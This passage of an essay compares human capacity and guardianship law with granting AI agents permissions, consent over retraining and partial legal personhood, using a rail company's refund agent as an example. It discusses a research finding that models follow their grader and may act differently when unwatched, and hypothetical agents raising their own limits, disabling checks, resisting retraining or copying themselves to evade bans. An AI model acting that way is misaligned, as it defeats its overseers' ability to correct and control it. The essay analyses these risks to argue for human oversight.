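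Even a consistent objection shouldn't stop the retraining, because an agent with a veto could protect the fault the company is trying to remove. The company should keep this decision permanently, as PG's carers did with decisions about her care and contact, but give the agent's answer some weight. It could question several copies in several wordings, record their reasons, look for a smaller change that would fix the fault, and store the old version in case it needs to be restored. These steps would take little effort, and an objection might reveal a problem with the plan. However, the company would be acting in its own interests, whereas the law required PG's carers to act in her best interests.

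### Consent from a self that may not survive

Giving the agent a right to consent would raise a problem that rarely comes up for patients. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked language models from six families to write constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the characters in a debate, such as an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses, and 35 sessions included rules about consent. Some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone rewrote its values, merged it with another agent or restored it to an earlier version.

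No clause covered whether an agent's consent to retraining would bind the retrained agent. A patient who consents to an operation expects to be the same person afterwards, but a retrained agent may differ greatly from the one that consented. The retrained agent's approval would be even weaker evidence than Jessica's approval of her treatment, since a company could train its agent to approve.

These constitutions don't show that the models want a right to consent, because the researchers had asked them to write a constitution for AI agents, and models trained on a great deal of human law would naturally borrow from it. They often borrowed legal language without the procedures for applying it. For example, 86 clauses dealt with ending an agent, but only 18 stated who could do it.

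They also grouped matters that a court would consider separately. Of 49 clauses about agents altering themselves, 41 made it a right, and none distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own aims. The rail company could make that distinction by letting the agent choose which notes to keep about timetables and ticket rules, where a bad choice does little harm. The company would still make every decision about the agent's aims and whether it keeps running.

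### Where the comparison with people breaks down

*Not Just Guardianship*, an American law review article, describes legal capacity as a right "presumptively afforded to all adults". Ruth's daughter has to prove that Ruth can't decide, whereas an AI agent starts with no authority and someone has to justify giving it any. When the evidence is poor, Ruth therefore remains free to decide, while the agent remains under control. This difference is reasonable for refunds, because the presumption protects people's interest in running their own lives and the agent has no such interest in the company's money. It is harder to justify for decisions about the agent itself, if the agent has interests.

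Thousands of copies of an agent may also have the same flaw. Suppose the company's copies handle 10,000 refunds in ten days. If 3 per cent go wrong independently, the company loses about £6,000. If the phrase that unlocks refunds works on every copy and customers share it online, the loss could approach £200,000. The agent's 97 per cent record might have been accurate until the phrase spread. A limit on each refund wouldn't help much, so the company needs a limit on the total that all copies can pay out in a day.

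Copying also makes AI systems easier to assess. The company can test one copy ten thousand times, apply the results to the rest and correct every copy at once, whereas an assessment of Ruth can't be applied to her neighbour.

An update can make those results obsolete. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats retraining as redesign because it can change a system's accuracy, fairness, explanations and even the functions it offers users. The online essay *Legal Personhood* similarly argues that if an upgrade let an AI system copy itself across a network, a court would find it harder to impose consequences on the system and might have to narrow its legal standing.

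Permissions could lapse when the model changes, like the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. But repeating every test after each small update would be expensive, and companies will be tempted to call most updates small. They could at least repeat the tests for the most dangerous permissions and keep the old version in use until the new one passes.

A system may also do well in a test because it is being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of its training. They taught the model that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted the opposite. Later versions tended to follow the grader more, and a late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The results show that a model can earn a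 good score by following its grader, and might behave differently once nobody is grading it. They don't show how released products behave, because none of these versions had been through safety training.

PG was also at her best during assessments, but because she was calm rather than because she was trying to pass. An employer can compare an agent's test results with its ordinary work and check some of that work at random. This only partly solves the problem, because an agent that suspects any job might be a test will behave well for as long as it suspects this. Limits that don't depend on its good behaviour, such as the daily cap on refunds, are safer.

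Ability is also weak evidence of aims. Someone assessing Ruth's capacity doesn't have to decide whether her plans are kind or wise, because other laws deal with people who harm others. A company that gave an agent authority for its ability alone would overlook the danger that worries many people most, that a capable agent might have bad aims. An agent skilled at issuing refunds could use that skill to send them to an accomplice.

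Narrow permissions reduce this danger, since an agent that can only issue refunds can do limited harm, whatever its goal. They work less well when permissions combine. An agent that is also allowed to change the website's software might be able to raise its own refund limit or disable the program that checks it. Even a perfect success rate at ordinary software work would not be good evidence that an agent should have that power.

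Finally, the assessor may profit from a particular result. A company that sells an agent gains when tests show that the agent is reliable, and a company that owns one gains if nobody finds that it has interests. People could also profit from legal standing for AI. Brensing cites the legal scholar LoPucki's warning that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility. Capacity law faces a similar problem when a relative who wants Ruth's flat reports that she is confused. The court can respond by hearing from someone independent. Outside testers could play the same role for AI, although they would need access that only the company can give. If the company also had to pay for its agent's mistakes, it would have a reason to want accurate results.

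### Part of a legal person

Some scholars would go beyond permissions and give AI systems limited legal standing. The former American judge Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, points out that the law has long given some people more rights than others, often out of prejudice, and has given rights to companies. She expects that judges will have to set the limits for AI. She thinks it would be prudent to limit an AI system's right to free speech, since a system with an unlimited right could spread misinformation on a huge scale.

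Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines the German category of partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), under which an entity has only the rights and duties that particular rules give it. German courts have applied it to unborn children and to companies not yet registered. The legal scholar Schirmer proposed it for AI systems, which he described as "sophisticated servants". Under that approach, the rail company's agent might be able to make a binding contract for a ticket without being able to own a house or demand a holiday.

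An ordinary legal person like Ruth is presumed to have every capacity unless someone justifies removing it. Partial capacity reverses that presumption, so someone must justify each capacity before it is granted. This answers the complaint that AI systems lack an adult's presumption of capacity. But German jurists defined the category in the 1930s, and it was used to strip Jews of their rights. Schirmer does not propose taking rights from those who already have them, as those jurists did, but a status this flexible still gives its holders no protection from the officials who define it.

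Under Schirmer's proposal, an AI system's capacities follow from its function, and Mocanu suggests registers that would list both. She notes that companies' statements of purpose are usually too vague to restrict what the companies do. A register could have the same problem if it described the rail agent's function as "helping customers". Mocanu also prefers to treat legal personhood as a gradient instead of a bundle, because the kind of right matters as well as the number. That seems true, but a judge couldn't use it to decide which right to add next.

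Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle whose parts societies can grant separately, as with property, where someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system might be open to punishment without having a vote. One example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem by letting courts seize a ship when its owner was out of reach, and a court could likewise seize an agent's money or stop its software.

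They also revive a Roman device, the *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to trade with, which limited the master's liability. An AI agent might have to hold a fund or insurance to pay for any damage it caused. The fund helps victims only if the money is still there when they claim. *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1*, from the same series of essays as *Legal Personhood*, describes AIXBT, a language model that held its own cryptocurrency. An intruder got into its control panel and made it send away about $100,000. Punishment may also fail, since a banned agent could copy itself and start again. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording each agent's ancestry so that a bad reputation carries over to its copies.

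A human being could relate to an AI system as an owner, who may alter or destroy property at will, or as a guardian, who must act for the ward's benefit. The rail company acts as an owner when it retrains its agent. If the agent had interests like PG's, the company would need to become something closer to a guardian, and would have to justify the retraining as good for the agent or necessary to protect others.

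But Leibo and colleagues want communities to assign personhood, as a set of rights and duties, based on what is useful rather than on whether a system is conscious or rational. Although this works well for deciding whom to sue, it gives weak protection to a being whose interests are inconvenient, since a community could find it useful to ignore them.

### Rights for beings that may not be persons

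In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that might be conscious and deserve the same consideration as people, but might be ordinary objects. Treating them as property risks something like slavery and murder. If people treat them as equals, a rescuer might let a human die to save two machines that probably feel nothing. Protecting them as animals are protected would forbid cruelty but still let people kill the systems for convenience.

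He then considers giving rights in proportion to the evidence. If a system named Billy were 15 per cent likely to be a person, it would get 15 per cent of a vote. A rescuer would save a group of Billies over one human being only if there were at least seven of them, because seven times 0.15 is just over one. The scheme produces absurd results. If the normal penalty for cheating someone out of $100 is $300, the penalty for cheating Billy out of $100 would be $45, leaving the cheat $55 ahead.

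Schwitzgebel finds "patchy" rights more workable. An AI system whose personhood is debatable would have full rights in some areas and none in others. For example, it might have free speech and protection from assault but no right to vote or reproduce. People could pause or modify it more readily than a human adult, though only through an official process. Lawmakers would withhold a right when granting it would endanger people more than it would help the system.

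Partial rights for Billy resemble limited guardianship, but they respond to a different kind of doubt. Nobody doubts that Ruth is a person, only which decisions she can make. Billy either deserves full consideration or doesn't, rather than being 15 per cent of a person, so partial rights are a compromise that will be wrong in either case.

Schwitzgebel makes this objection himself. If these systems deserve equality, giving them only some rights would make them second-class citizens. Those rights would still make it harder to shut them down, test them or change them when people needed to. The rail company would have to wait for an official hearing while customers went on using the phrase, and if the agent really were a person, even a fair hearing might not justify rewriting its mind. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) similarly concludes that if AI systems are persons, trying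 to control them and shape their aims may be ethically untenable. Schwitzgebel would prefer that nobody create debatable persons without real need. This is good advice, but the same uncertainty makes it hard for a company to know when it is about to create one.

### The case for a single rule

These complications make a flat rule attractive. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 American states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status. Wisconsin's bill would have barred them from marrying or holding any other right or responsibility, and declared that they are not conscious. Like the voting age, such a rule is predictable and costs little to administer, and a company can't get round it with a test result that overstates its system's capacity.

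A flat rule also avoids confusion about what a limited status means. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls hybrid forms of personality "another route to incoherence". It criticises one version in which society could create AI persons at will, without basing this on any feature of the systems, yet give them rights resembling fundamental human rights.

The strongest reason for a single rule may be that partial grants tend to grow. *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1* summarises a proposal by Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor in which the law would first limit what owners owe for their AI systems' contracts and recognise the legal effects of what those systems do. Further steps could lead to full legal personality. They describe these steps openly, but a society could also take them by accident. In the essay's hypothetical example, a court reasons that because only legal persons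 can trade shares, an AI system that has traded shares must be a legal person to some degree. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, likewise expects that some form of AI personhood may arrive because law develops by analogy, for instance with the rights of companies.

Permissions already grow in a similar way, as the broad standing rules of many Claude Code users show.

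A guest article in AI Frontiers replies that the exclusion bills are premature and that lawmakers should keep their options open. Part of the Wisconsin bill was certainly a mistake, because a legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine is conscious, though it can decide who may marry. The rest is more defensible than it sounds. It concerned what AI systems could hold in their own right, so the rail company could presumably still have let its agent issue refunds in the company's name. A state can refuse AI systems any legal standing and still let businesses choose which decisions to delegate to them.

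Decision-specific grants also require someone who can revoke them, and nobody can do that once a model's weights are public. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore has to consider the most dangerous thing anyone might do with the model rather than the average task.

Some matters call for a fixed rule, even for a hosted agent. An agent that controls its own training, permissions, monitoring or copying can undo every other limit, so one mistaken grant could leave the company unable to correct the others. If the company never grants these powers, it doesn't need to assess whether the agent can handle them. Assessment is worthwhile for refunds and reversible software changes, because mistakes there stay small and the company can learn from them.

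The company can keep those smaller grants from growing unnoticed by giving each one an end date. A grant then lapses unless a named person reviews the agent's recent work and renews it. Renewals have to be rare, or the manager who handles them will develop approval fatigue too.
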